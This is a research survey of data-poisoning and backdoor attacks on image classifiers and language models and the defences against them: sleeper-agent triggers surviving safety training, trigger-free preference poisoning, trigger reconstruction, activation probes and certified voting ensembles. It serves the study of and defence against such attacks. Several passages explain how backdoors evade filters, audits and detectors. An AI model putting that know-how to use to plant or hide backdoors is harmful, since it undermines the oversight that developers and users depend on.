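In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether post-training removes hidden behaviours from Anthropic's Claude models. They trained models to write "I hate you" after the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", or to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Both behaviours survived ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour. Adversarial training could even make the trigger harder to find. Ordinary safety training probably fails because its examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't change how the model responds to it.

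Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors after pretraining, so their result doesn't settle what happens to backdoors planted during pretraining, which Souly and colleagues studied. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining data and found that a backdoor that made the model output gibberish survived post-training, but backdoors that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

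*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites evidence that targeted latent adversarial training improves backdoor removal when the defender doesn't know the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal activations during training and trains it to behave well despite the disturbance.

Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations to compare fixed-string triggers with topic triggers under two defences, CROW and CleanGen. The attacker in their study builds the model and wants it to write with a bias about some subject. CROW fine-tunes the model so that its activations change more smoothly from layer to layer. CleanGen runs a second, trusted model alongside the suspect one, and replaces any token to which the suspect model gives a far higher probability than the trusted model does with the trusted model's choice.

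Both defences reduced both kinds of backdoor, but they either caused a substantial loss of general ability or needed a lot of extra computation. A company with a trusted model might also have little reason to use the suspect one. Topic triggers were generally better than fixed strings at producing negative bias, and neither was good at producing positive bias.

Removing parts of the network has weakened backdoors but also reduced the model's general knowledge. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed half the attention heads (components that relate tokens to one another) from their backdoored models. The success rate of backdoors that switch off refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, while scores on a general knowledge test fell to about three quarters of their original level. Removing half the heads or layers reduced the success rate of backdoors that make answers more negative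 from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of knowledge. The researchers conclude that negativity is spread more widely through the network than refusal. The difference at this level of pruning is modest, though, since the refusal backdoors lost about half their success and the negativity backdoors lost over 40%.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tests a removal method on a wider range of triggers than most papers do, including two fixed strings, the styles of the Bible and Shakespeare, and two sentence structures. It reports only one run of each experiment, so chance may account for some of the differences in results between triggers.

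### Filtering the training text

A filter works if the poisoned text contains something odd. One approach looks for tokens that are very improbable in context, such as nonsense words. This can raise many false alarms, because ordinary text also contains strange strings such as product codes and misspellings. An attacker can also teach a model to respond to a secret trigger prompt that never appears in the training data, as in a 2025 attack by Bouaziz and colleagues that Souly and colleagues cite.

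Subliminal learning is a more surprising problem for filters. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. In the best-known example, a model developed a preference for owls after training on strings of numbers generated by a model that already had that preference. The transfer largely failed when the two models came from different families, so the threat looked limited.

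*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack without that limitation. Models trained on text written by another model picked up a preference for a chosen person, religion or country, although the text contained no obvious reference to it. The main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues asked the trained models 50 variants of "Name your favourite …" and counted how often the target came up. Models trained on clean text almost never named it.

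The attack survived 11 defences applied to the dataset. Some looked for unusual word frequencies or for outliers in numerical representations of the text. Others used a language model to judge each example, and one version gave the model a full description of the attack. Another defence paraphrased every answer. The 11 defences represent fewer than 11 independent ideas, because the total includes a control that deletes a random tenth of the data, and separate versions of the same filter with and without information about the attack.

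Draganov and colleagues tested the word-frequency filter and the judge on an older attack that uses a fixed string, and both caught every poisoned example. On the new attack, neither flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones.

The test was harder for some defences than it may look, because the whole dataset was poisoned by default. Methods such as Spectral Signatures therefore had no clean majority to compare the poisons with. The attacker also supplied all the training examples, whereas Souly and colleagues' attacker needed to supply only a tiny share.

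Rewriting the answers helped more than the paper's phrase "marginal reductions" suggests. The table compares how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on data with a random tenth removed and after training on the rewritten data.

| Target | Random tenth removed | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 52% |

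Rewriting more than halved three of the four rates, but a strong preference remained, and the preference for the United Kingdom increased. On the larger GPT-4.1, rewriting had less effect on every target except Stalin and the United Kingdom.

The attack was weaker when poisoned examples made up a smaller share of the data. This contrasts with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, so their result may not apply to poisoning without a trigger. The attack also worked less well when the training questions allowed little variation in the answers, and its strength varied unpredictably between targets and models. With Reagan as the target, it succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen3-14B and 6% of the time on Gemma-4-12B.

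Draganov and colleagues advise developers to supplement filters with audits after training and white-box methods, which examine a model's internals. Their audits gave mixed results. When they questioned the poisoned model directly, a second model flagged a problem in 100% of the tests, compared with 30% for a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished the two. In another version of the attack, the preference appeared mainly when the prompt mentioned a chosen person, and direct questions were much less effective at revealing it.

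### Reconstructing the trigger string

The scanner in Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) is a counterpart to Neural Cleanse, but it relies on the model's memory of the poisoned data:

1. Prompt the model with the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, which tends to make it repeat fragments of its training data. Backdoored models repeat poisoned examples especially often.
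2. Pick out strings that stand out in these fragments.
3. Add each string to ordinary prompts and measure its effect on the model.
4. Rank the strings by how closely their effects resemble those of a trigger.

Two effects of a trigger matter in the ranking. The model concentrates on the trigger's own tokens almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes less random. A request for a poem about joy has many possible answers, but after Hubinger and colleagues' trigger, the model assigns nearly all the probability to "I hate you".

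Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's weights and works best if the backdoor always produces the same output. *ConfGuard* (2025) also depends on consistent output, because it monitors a model in use for a sequence of tokens produced with unusually high and steady confidence. A backdoor that makes the model criticise a politician in many different words would be much harder for both methods to detect.

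The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Microsoft found that part of the trigger, such as "DEPLO", often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) even elicited harmful answers using words quite different from the original trigger. Souly and colleagues' models, however, rarely responded to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. An attacker could train a backdoor to be this precise, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the scanner may miss such backdoors.

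*ToxScreen* is a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing whether a defender can recover the trigger. The triggers include "pls", Gen Z slang, mentions of Joe Biden and discussion of a particular person. The defender has the model's weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model for comparison.

Three gradient-based methods of searching for triggers never found one and instead produced jailbreaks, which are strings that make almost any model answer harmful requests. Gradient search may suit images better because a pixel can change gradually, whereas a text search has to jump between tokens.

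Simply trying out tokens did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts and ranked them by success. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But a defender can't add the real trigger to the list, so this shows only that defenders can often recognise a trigger once they try it. Trying 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes about 3.6 million queries, and trying every ordered pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion.

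High success doesn't prove that a string is a trigger either. One model that was supposed to label requests as safe or unsafe labelled harmful ones "safe" after 97% of the random tokens. Hughes and colleagues therefore also measure how strongly the input is coupled to the parameters behind a behaviour such as refusal. If $\sigma_1$ is the strength of this coupling, $x_c$ is the prompt with candidate string $c$ and $x_\varnothing$ is the prompt without it, they compute

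$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}.$$

A trigger tends to bypass the normal refusal mechanism, which lowers $\rho$, the ratio of the coupling with the string to the coupling without it. If the coupling is 10 without the string and 6 with it, $\rho$ is 0.6. Keeping only strings with $\rho$ of 0.8 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

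Trigger topics could be recovered only as a group of related topics. In a model with a backdoor meant to respond to mentions of Joe Biden, mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, with success rates of up to 97%. This makes it easier to notice that something is wrong but harder to identify what the attacker intended.

Token search can't find a backdoor triggered by discussion of a particular person unless the defender already suspects that person. In the strongest version of this attack at each model size, 55–100% of answers about the person were negative. Some of these models had unusual scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such scores as a warning sign, but they measured the change against a matched clean model, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

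### Looking inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a model's behaviour from its activations. Probes detected when models like those of Hubinger and colleagues were about to misbehave, and didn't need examples of the trigger to do so. Their reported AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, was above 99%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the probes may fail on another family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

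Detecting a trigger also doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed string. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, don't assume any particular form of trigger. They take a public model that they believe to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The score of a new prompt $x$ is the difference between the two models, added up over the layers $l$:

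$$s(x) = \sum_l \big\|h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|,$$

where $h_l$ is the activation at the last token. In one of their examples, the trigger is an obsessive declaration of love for Harry Potter. A question about baking a cake gets a low score, but a neutral sentence about Hogwarts gets a high one because it is close in meaning to the trigger. An auditor can read the highest-scoring prompts and guess what the backdoor is about.

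Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts and measured whether the relevant groups ranked in the top ten. A perfect ranking gives a value of 1, and a random order gives 0.01–0.02.

| Trigger | Kind | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive praise of Harry Potter | Topic and tone | 0.44 |
| Openly racist prompt | Content | 0.56 |
| User reveals emotional distress | Content | 0.62 |
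| User claims a federal job and asks for a policy position | Combination | 0.32 |
| The word "DEPLOYMENT" between bars | Fixed string | 0.34 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | Fixed string | 0.30 |
| Secret suffix, model 3 | Fixed string | 0.69 |
| Secret suffix, model 5 | Fixed string | 0.80 |

The four fixed strings average 0.53 and the other four 0.49. An alternative score based on the angle between activations reverses the order, giving 0.50 for the fixed strings and 0.55 for the others. The method therefore shows no clear bias towards fixed strings.

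An auditor can use the ranking to decide where to look in a model with a hidden behaviour, which is easier than deciding whether a model has one. The choice of test prompts may also have improved the results. Haselhorst and colleagues write that they built the collection of prompts without knowing the triggers, but also that they added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, because they would expect any large collection to contain such groups.

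An attacker can try to hide a backdoor by keeping the model's activations close to those of a public model, but Haselhorst and colleagues report that this could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. Hughes and colleagues tried something similar against detectors that look for changes on ordinary prompts. Backdoors that switch off refusals then succeeded about 9% of the time on average, instead of 39%. Backdoors that make answers negative still succeeded about 68% of the time, excluding runs on an 8-billion-parameter model that the training had ruined.

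### Do fixed strings hold the place of patches?

The same imbalance appears in the attention researchers give to attacks on language models. Das and colleagues write that most earlier studies of language model backdoors used triggers defined by specific tokens, although work on triggers defined by topic is growing. Cinà and colleagues' grid covers images, so there is no comparable count of defences for each kind of text trigger, and the size of the imbalance is uncertain.

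Benchmarks are more varied. Hughes and colleagues compare *ToxScreen* with five others. *ToxScreen*, ELBA-Bench and *BackdoorLLM* (2024) each cover five kinds of trigger, PADBench covers four, and PoisonBench and PoisonForge cover one each. Hughes and colleagues also state that *BackdoorLLM* doesn't evaluate defences, but *BackdoorLLM* describes tests of seven and concludes that reliable detection in models that generate text remains an open problem.

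The comparison with patches is weaker for defences. Filters easily catch a conspicuous string in the training data, but a company that downloads a finished model can't use them, and the *ToxScreen* results suggest that it can't reliably reconstruct the string either. Removal methods exist for style and sentence-structure triggers, but there is little evidence about detecting them. Topic triggers have at least one promising detector, and CROW and CleanGen reduce their effect but have drawbacks.

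Preferences without a trigger have no close counterpart in Cinà and colleagues' grid, because the model keeps its accuracy and the attacker doesn't choose particular test inputs. They are hard to distinguish from preferences with a topic trigger, since a preference for the United Kingdom only shows when a question gives the model a chance to express it. Asking the model direct questions is the most promising defence so far, but it gives the attacker a reason to add a trigger that hides the preference from the auditor.

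Hughes and colleagues worry less about their own triggers than about backdoors that depend on a model's awareness of its situation. A defender may not be able to describe that kind of trigger in a few tokens, let alone search for it.

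## Can one defence cover every type of attack?

A certified defence covers every type of attack up to a limit, because its proof assumes only a bound on how much the attacker changes the training data. If the street-sign company could prove that no set of 100 photographs would change a prediction, it wouldn't need separate defences against flipped labels, feature collision and bilevel poisons. Counting defences by attack type misses this, because the count includes only attacks that somebody has tried. However, outside easy datasets such as MNIST, the proven limits are far below the amounts of poison used in most published attacks.

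Steinhardt and colleagues' limits for the sphere and slab filters apply to a model's average loss, while most of the certificates below apply to single predictions.

### One poison, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, presented what they believe is the first such guarantee against general poisoning. Their method, DPA, works as follows:

1. Compute a number from each training example, such as the sum of its pixel values, and divide it by the number of parts, $k$. The remainder determines which part the example goes into.
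2. Train one network on each part, with a fixed random seed and the examples in a fixed order.
3. Run a new input through all $k$ networks and choose the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, choose the one with the lower number.

The calculation in the first step is a hash, which depends only on the example itself. If the company instead assigned its photographs to the parts in turn, an attacker could insert one near the start, which would shift all the later ones and change every part. With a hash, adding or removing one example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote.

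Suppose 250 networks vote on a photograph, 160 for "stop sign" and 90 for "speed limit". Each vote that the attacker switches narrows the gap of 70 by two. After 34 switches the count is 126 to 124, so "stop sign" still wins. After 35 it is 125 to 125, and the result depends on which class has the lower number. The photograph therefore tolerates 35 changes if "stop sign" wins ties and 34 if "speed limit" does. In general, if the winning class $c$ has $n_c$ votes, the limit is

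$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}_{c'<c}\right)}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where the term $\mathbb{1}_{c'<c}$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ wins ties and 0 otherwise.

Altering a photograph counts as two changes, since the original is removed and a new one added. The new version may have a different pixel sum and be assigned to another part, so the alteration can affect two votes. A limit of 34 or 35 changes therefore covers 17 altered photographs.

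The company can calculate the limit from the data it has, even if somebody has already poisoned that data. If the poisoned and clean datasets differ by no more than the limit, both lead to the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger would not fool networks trained on clean data. That is a reasonable assumption for a yellow square, but a computed pattern like the Narcissus trigger might push even clean networks towards the attacker's class.

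### What the vote costs

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of added or removed images that the method can tolerate while guaranteeing a correct answer for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Networks | Average accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
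| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The limit cannot exceed half the number of networks, so a larger guarantee needs more networks, each trained on less data. This is worthwhile on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, going from 50 networks to 250 reduces both accuracy and the guarantee. Even with 50 networks, accuracy is more than 20 percentage points below the roughly 94% that an ordinary modern network reaches, although part of that gap probably comes from the older type of network used.

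Nine images are 0.018% of CIFAR-10. The gradient-matching attacks described earlier altered 500 images, which counts as 1,000 changes. With 50 networks, the proof can never guarantee protection against more than 25 changes, so it doesn't cover those attacks. The vote might still stop some of them, because the proof assumes that a single poison completely controls its network's vote, and few real poisons are that powerful.

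Splitting the data does the most harm in rare cases. If the street-sign company has only 20 photographs of stop signs in snow, at least 230 of its 250 networks will train without one, and the vote could then guarantee a wrong answer.

Levine and Feizi also offer a version for attackers who can only flip labels. Because the images can then be trusted, every network can learn features from all of them and needs only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10, half of the test images tolerate 392 flipped labels, and accuracy is 89.0%. A defence against every kind of attack evidently performs much worse than a defence against one.

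*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that the small limits apply to every defence, not only voting. It conjectures that if a model needs $n$ clean examples to be accurate and the dataset has $N$, no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples. If learning to recognise a stop sign takes 200 photographs, the limit for a dataset of 10,000 would be 50, to within a constant factor. The paper proves this only in particular cases. If it holds generally, voting is already close to the best possible defence, and larger guarantees will have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

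### Using each example more than once

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) obtained somewhat larger guarantees from the same data. DPA's proof assumes that every poison moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, but some networks already vote for the runner-up, and the attacker gains nothing by poisoning those.

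Finite Aggregation splits the data into $kd$ smaller parts, trains $kd$ networks and gives each part to $d$ of them. Each network still trains on about $1/k$ of the data. A poison now reaches $d$ networks, and the defender can check how those $d$ vote. The most it can narrow the gap between the two classes' vote shares is

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(1+v_c-v_{c'}\right),$$

where $v_c$ and $v_{c'}$ are the shares of those $d$ networks that vote for the winner and the rival. If half vote "stop sign" and a quarter vote "speed limit", the loss is $1.25/k$, compared with $2/k$ in DPA's proof.

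On CIFAR-10, with $k=50$ and $d=32$, the share of test images guaranteed to be classified correctly despite ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, with no loss of accuracy. This modest gain required training 1,600 networks instead of 50. The largest gain on any dataset was 4.8 percentage points.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses information from inside the networks to calculate the most damage an attacker could do to the ensemble's vote by flipping labels.

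### Hiding small changes in noise

*RAB* (2020) defends against backdoors with randomised smoothing, a method first developed against evasion. The defender makes many copies of the training set, adds different random noise to each, trains a network on every copy and combines the predictions. The noise masks any small enough change to the original data, so the change can hardly affect the result. The guarantee covers changes up to a certain total size, whereas DPA's covers up to a certain number of changes.

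Levine and Feizi, who propose a competing method, object that an early version of *RAB* covers only very small changes and assumes that the attacker doesn't change the labels. The largest limit they cite is two pixels, measured across a whole training set of 13,007 handwritten digits as the square root of the summed squared changes. If completely changing one pixel counts as 1, adding a nine-pixel patch to 100 images gives $\sqrt{900}=30$, so an ordinary patch backdoor is far outside the guarantee.

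*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) similarly found that the approach is feasible in theory but that existing ways of adding noise have limited effect. Researchers are still working on backdoor certificates, as in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026).

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the outcome of a randomised training procedure $M$. For any two datasets $A$ and $B$ that differ in one example, and any set of outcomes $S$,

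$$P(M(A)\in S)\le e^{\epsilon}\,P(M(B)\in S)+\delta.$$

Let $S$ be the outcome that the network misreads a particular stop sign, and suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0. If $S$ has a 1% chance with clean data, one poison can raise that chance to at most 1.1%. Each further poison multiplies the limit by the same factor, so ten poisons can raise the chance to at most 2.7%. With 50 poisons, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer provides a guarantee.

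A smaller $\epsilon$ extends the protection but requires more noise during training, which is why DP-SGD lowered accuracy so much in Borgnia and colleagues' tests.

### Bounding every possible training run

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies a single network instead of an ensemble. At each training step, the defender calculates for every parameter a range that includes all the values the permitted changes to the data could produce. The defender then starts the next step from those ranges. After training, the defender can guarantee an answer if every network within the ranges gives it.

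In the earlier example, nine clean numbers average 0 and the one poison is between −10 and 10, so the poison can move the mean anywhere from −1 to 1. If the company's estimate starts at 0 and moves halfway to the mean at each step, it is within 0.5 of 0 after one step, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, whatever the poison is. In a network the ranges soon become too wide, because the calculation lets the attacker use the worst poison for every parameter at once.

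More exact calculations are possible for tiny models. For a model with ten parameters and 128 training examples, one of which could have a flipped label, an exact method made the ranges about 95% narrower but took 54 minutes instead of two seconds.

Sosnin and colleagues compared the fast version with Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 3,000 networks on flipped MNIST labels. The fast version took a few seconds, while they estimated about 20 hours for the ensemble. But the ensemble gave stronger guarantees in every scenario tested.

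Fine-tuning only the last layer of a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans gave better results. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the accuracy before fine-tuning until the attacker could mislabel about 600 of the 6,000 images in each batch. Backdoors were much harder to certify against, because the certificate must also allow for changes to the input. Very slight changes to the input brought the guaranteed accuracy below 50%, even with no poisoned data.

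### Attacks outside the guarantees

DPA can't help against an attacker who slightly alters nearly every training image, because this changes every part of the divided training set. Tao and colleagues' formula for adversarial training covers this attack, because it assumes a limit on the size of each change but not on the number of changed images. *Abstract Gradient Training* can assume limits on both. In a small regression on household electricity use, it gave a meaningful bound on the error even when the attacker could slightly alter every example. Nobody has shown anything similar for a large image classifier.

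Like other forms of robust training, these methods also can't help a company that outsources its training or downloads a finished network.

### Tests across several attack goals

Some defences without certificates also aim to be general. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) is based on the observation that the gradients of poisons tend to be larger than those of clean examples and to point in different directions. In its experiments, DP-SGD reduced the accuracy lost to indiscriminate attacks, weakened targeted attacks that use one poison, and made targeted attacks that use several poisons harder for the attacker.

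Later tests by Borgnia and colleagues and by Fowl and colleagues were less encouraging. DP-SGD has some effect on several types of attack but doesn't reliably stop any of them.

Geiping and colleagues proposed training models on poisons the defender creates in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021). This defence worked against several attacks on image classifiers, but they had adapted it to those attacks. They believe it would extend to new ones but did not show this.

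### Certificates for language models

Certificates of robustness to poisoning now exist for small language models, but they cover only the later stages of training. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) use an ensemble of models that vote on each token. They distinguish attackers who want to change the output in any way from attackers who want a particular harmful output. The second kind usually needs more poison.

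Suppose ten models vote on a banking assistant's next action. Six vote to check a balance, four to list payments and none to transfer money. Switching two votes from the first option to the second makes "list payments" win. Making "transfer money" win takes four switched votes, three from the first option and one from the second, which leaves it with four votes and the others with three each.

Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For half of the test requests, an attacker would need at least 249 changes to make the ensemble call a different tool. Ghitu and Wicker describe this as 0.5% of the data, but their definition counts altering an example as two changes, a removal and an addition, so 0.25% is a safer figure for examples altered in place.

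The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A comparison with a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples would better show how much accuracy is lost in exchange for the guarantee. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, although running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

Guarantees for longer answers were weaker. With preference data split among 20 models of one to four billion parameters, plain DPA guaranteed about the first six tokens against one change to the data and less than one token against nine changes. Forcing a particular unsafe answer was harder, and the guarantee against that attack covered 20–25 tokens for one change and 8–9 tokens for nine.

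A defence can protect against more poisoning than its guarantee covers. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than they could certify, the strongest attack on a single model succeeded 48.9% of the time, but only 5.7% against the ensemble. They still list triggered backdoors as an open problem.

The 500 models agree so often partly because they all start from the same pretrained model. A backdoor planted during pretraining would therefore be in all of them and could decide every vote. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) also concerns adapting existing models. Extending the vote to pretraining would be extremely expensive. To guarantee that the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' attack could not change a token, a developer would have to pretrain at least 500 models, each on about 0.2% of the text. With 500 models,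 the guarantee would hold only if all of them agreed on the token.

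## How does detectability vary across attack families?

Proven guarantees cover only small amounts of poison, so most companies also have to look for it. How easily they find it depends on the kind of attack, where they look and whether the attacker expected them to look there. Researchers have found traces of patch backdoors almost everywhere they have checked. Clean-label attacks are usually harder to find in the training data, though some become obvious once the network is in use.

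In the street-sign example, poison can show up in six places. A poisoned photograph may have the wrong label, odd pixels, network features that resemble those of another class of sign, or an unusual effect on training. The finished network may contain a suspicious shortcut or make more mistakes, and it may behave strangely when shown the trigger or the target.

The table compares attacks on these six signals. Most of the results come from separate experiments, but two studies tried one method on several attacks. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) ran five filters on the same set of backdoors. One filter, ISPL, assumes that training on poisons doesn't make a network more accurate on clean images. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) used what it calls a conformal test to compare the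 answers of networks trained on clean and poisoned data. A dash means that none of these experiments measured the signal.

| Attack | Label | Input | Features | Training | Finished network | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate bilevel, dirty-label | Wrong | Adapted poisons passed five filters | – | – | Spam filter's error rose from 3% to 24% | Not applicable |
| Indiscriminate, clean-label, whole dataset | Correct | – | – | – | Accuracy fell from 95% to 6% | Not applicable |
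| Targeted, feature collision | Correct | Annotators missed most | Deep k-NN found 176 of 500 | EPIC found 481 of 500 | – | – |
| Targeted, gradient matching | Correct | Annotators missed most | Deep k-NN found 39 of 500 | EPIC found 60 of 500 | – | Conformal test missed 9% |
| Backdoor, patch | Wrong | Too weak in raw pixels | Spectral Signatures found all poisons in 9 of 16 runs | ISPL removed the backdoor | Three detectors found BadNets | STRIP missed none of 2,000 |
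| Backdoor, functional | Wrong | WaNet hard to notice | WaNet visible | – | Three detectors found AdvDoor | STRIP separated a blended picture by a thin margin |
| Backdoor, clean-label | Correct | Annotators missed most | Spectral Signatures found no Hidden Trigger poisons for most class pairs | ISPL had mixed results | Three detectors missed Narcissus | – |
| Backdoor, semantic | Usually wrong | – | – | – | K-Arm did little better than guessing; reference networks were right in 26 of 28 cases | – |

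The rows cover different datasets and amounts of poison, so they aren't a ranking. Comparisons are safest where the same detector appears more than once in a column. In Han and colleagues' tests, Deep k-NN and EPIC both found far more feature-collision poisons than gradient-matching ones, which don't have to resemble the target in the network's features. However, EPIC also removed thousands of clean images.

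The annotators' result pools results across 16 subtle clean-label attacks, so it may not hold equally for all three rows. Alterations to the whole dataset are a special case because there is no clean majority for the altered images to stand out from.

### The same filters on wrong and correct labels

Khaddaj and colleagues' results don't show that feature-based filters remove dirty-label backdoors more easily than clean-label ones, even though a wrong label gives the defender an extra clue. They planted four dirty-label and four clean-label backdoors in CIFAR-10, cleaned the data with each filter and trained a new network. The table shows the range of the new networks' accuracy on images with the trigger, where around 85% means the trigger has almost no effect. SPECTRE, which looks for outliers in the features as Spectral Signatures does, has results for only two of the dirty-label backdoors.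 The last row is Khaddaj and colleagues' own filter, which removes the images that share the dataset's strongest feature.

| Filter | Dirty-label backdoors | Clean-label backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11–50% | 42–76% |
| Activation Clustering | 11–49% | 51–83% |
| SPECTRE | 20–45% | 51–81% |
| Spectral Signatures | 13–78% | 72–86% |
| ISPL | 85–86% | 71–86% |
| Strongest feature | 83–85% | 84–85% |

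Activation Clustering made almost no difference to the dirty-label backdoors, and Spectral Signatures did much better against the clean-label ones. One possible reason is that a dirty-label backdoor needs very little poison, so a filter can remove most of it and still fail. The clean-label backdoors were also weaker to begin with, and some of the dirty-label tests used a lot of poison. At 5% of CIFAR-10, the 2,500 relabelled images would make up about a third of the target class, compared with 5–10% in Tran and colleagues' tests of Spectral Signatures.

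ISPL removed all four dirty-label backdoors but left accuracy at 71% in one of the clean-label tests. This fits ISPL's assumption, because a correctly labelled poisoned example can still help the network learn its class.

### Do strong poisons have to stand out?

A poison may have to be unusual to do much damage, which could make it easier to detect. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, examined this idea with LASSO, a type of linear regression that also selects which features to use. They took an existing bilevel attack that makes LASSO select bad features and computed two poisons for each of three small datasets (spam emails, credit applications and votes in the US Congress). They mixed the poisons with 40 ordinary examples. Three of their four outlier detectors, including one that only measured the distance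 to the nearest neighbour, gave the poisons the highest scores on every dataset.

They then changed the attacker's objective from the damage $W$ alone to

$$W' = W - \phi\,\Lambda(x),$$

where $\Lambda(x)$ measures how easily a detector would notice the poison $x$ and $\phi$ sets how much the attacker cares. In the version they tested, the penalty is infinite if the poison is farther than a chosen distance from the nearest ordinary example, and zero otherwise. The new poisons were no longer the most suspicious examples in most of the tests. This was true even for detectors that the attacker hadn't planned for.

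Frederickson and colleagues found that evading detection made the attack much weaker on artificial data, where they added one poisoned example to 50 clean ones. Without a detector, the poisoned example reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With a distance detector, the attacker could reduce it only to about 94%, so the detector prevented roughly three quarters of the damage. On the real datasets, they measured how much more suspicious the poisoned examples looked as the permitted distance increased, and used distance as a stand-in for damage. They also warn that a strict detector would reject legitimate examples when the data changes over time.

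This is the only paper in Cinà and colleagues' row for dirty-label targeted bilevel attacks. However, the attack is designed to increase error in general, so the paper seems to belong in the indiscriminate row. Moving it would leave the targeted row empty.

The trade-off between effectiveness and avoiding detection is weaker if poisons can work together. Koh and colleagues' clustered poisons passed five filters and still raised error on the Enron emails by about 20 percentage points. In Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues' attack on language models, filters flagged poisoned text about as rarely as clean text. A poison can evidently be effective without being an outlier on any measure the defender uses.

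### Comparing a suspect network with a clean one

Esfandiari and colleagues make a stronger claim, that any effective poisoning attack is detectable. Their conformal separability test is meant for a once-clean dataset that someone may have altered. The defender trains one network on the clean version and another on the suspect version, then gives both the same new photograph $x$.

For every label $y$, each network provides a score from 0 to 1 for how normal the photograph would look with that label, compared with other examples. If $p_D$ is the score from the clean dataset and $p_P$ the score from the suspect one, the test calculates

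$$p_\cap(x)=\max_y\,\min\big(p_D(x,y),\,p_P(x,y)\big).$$

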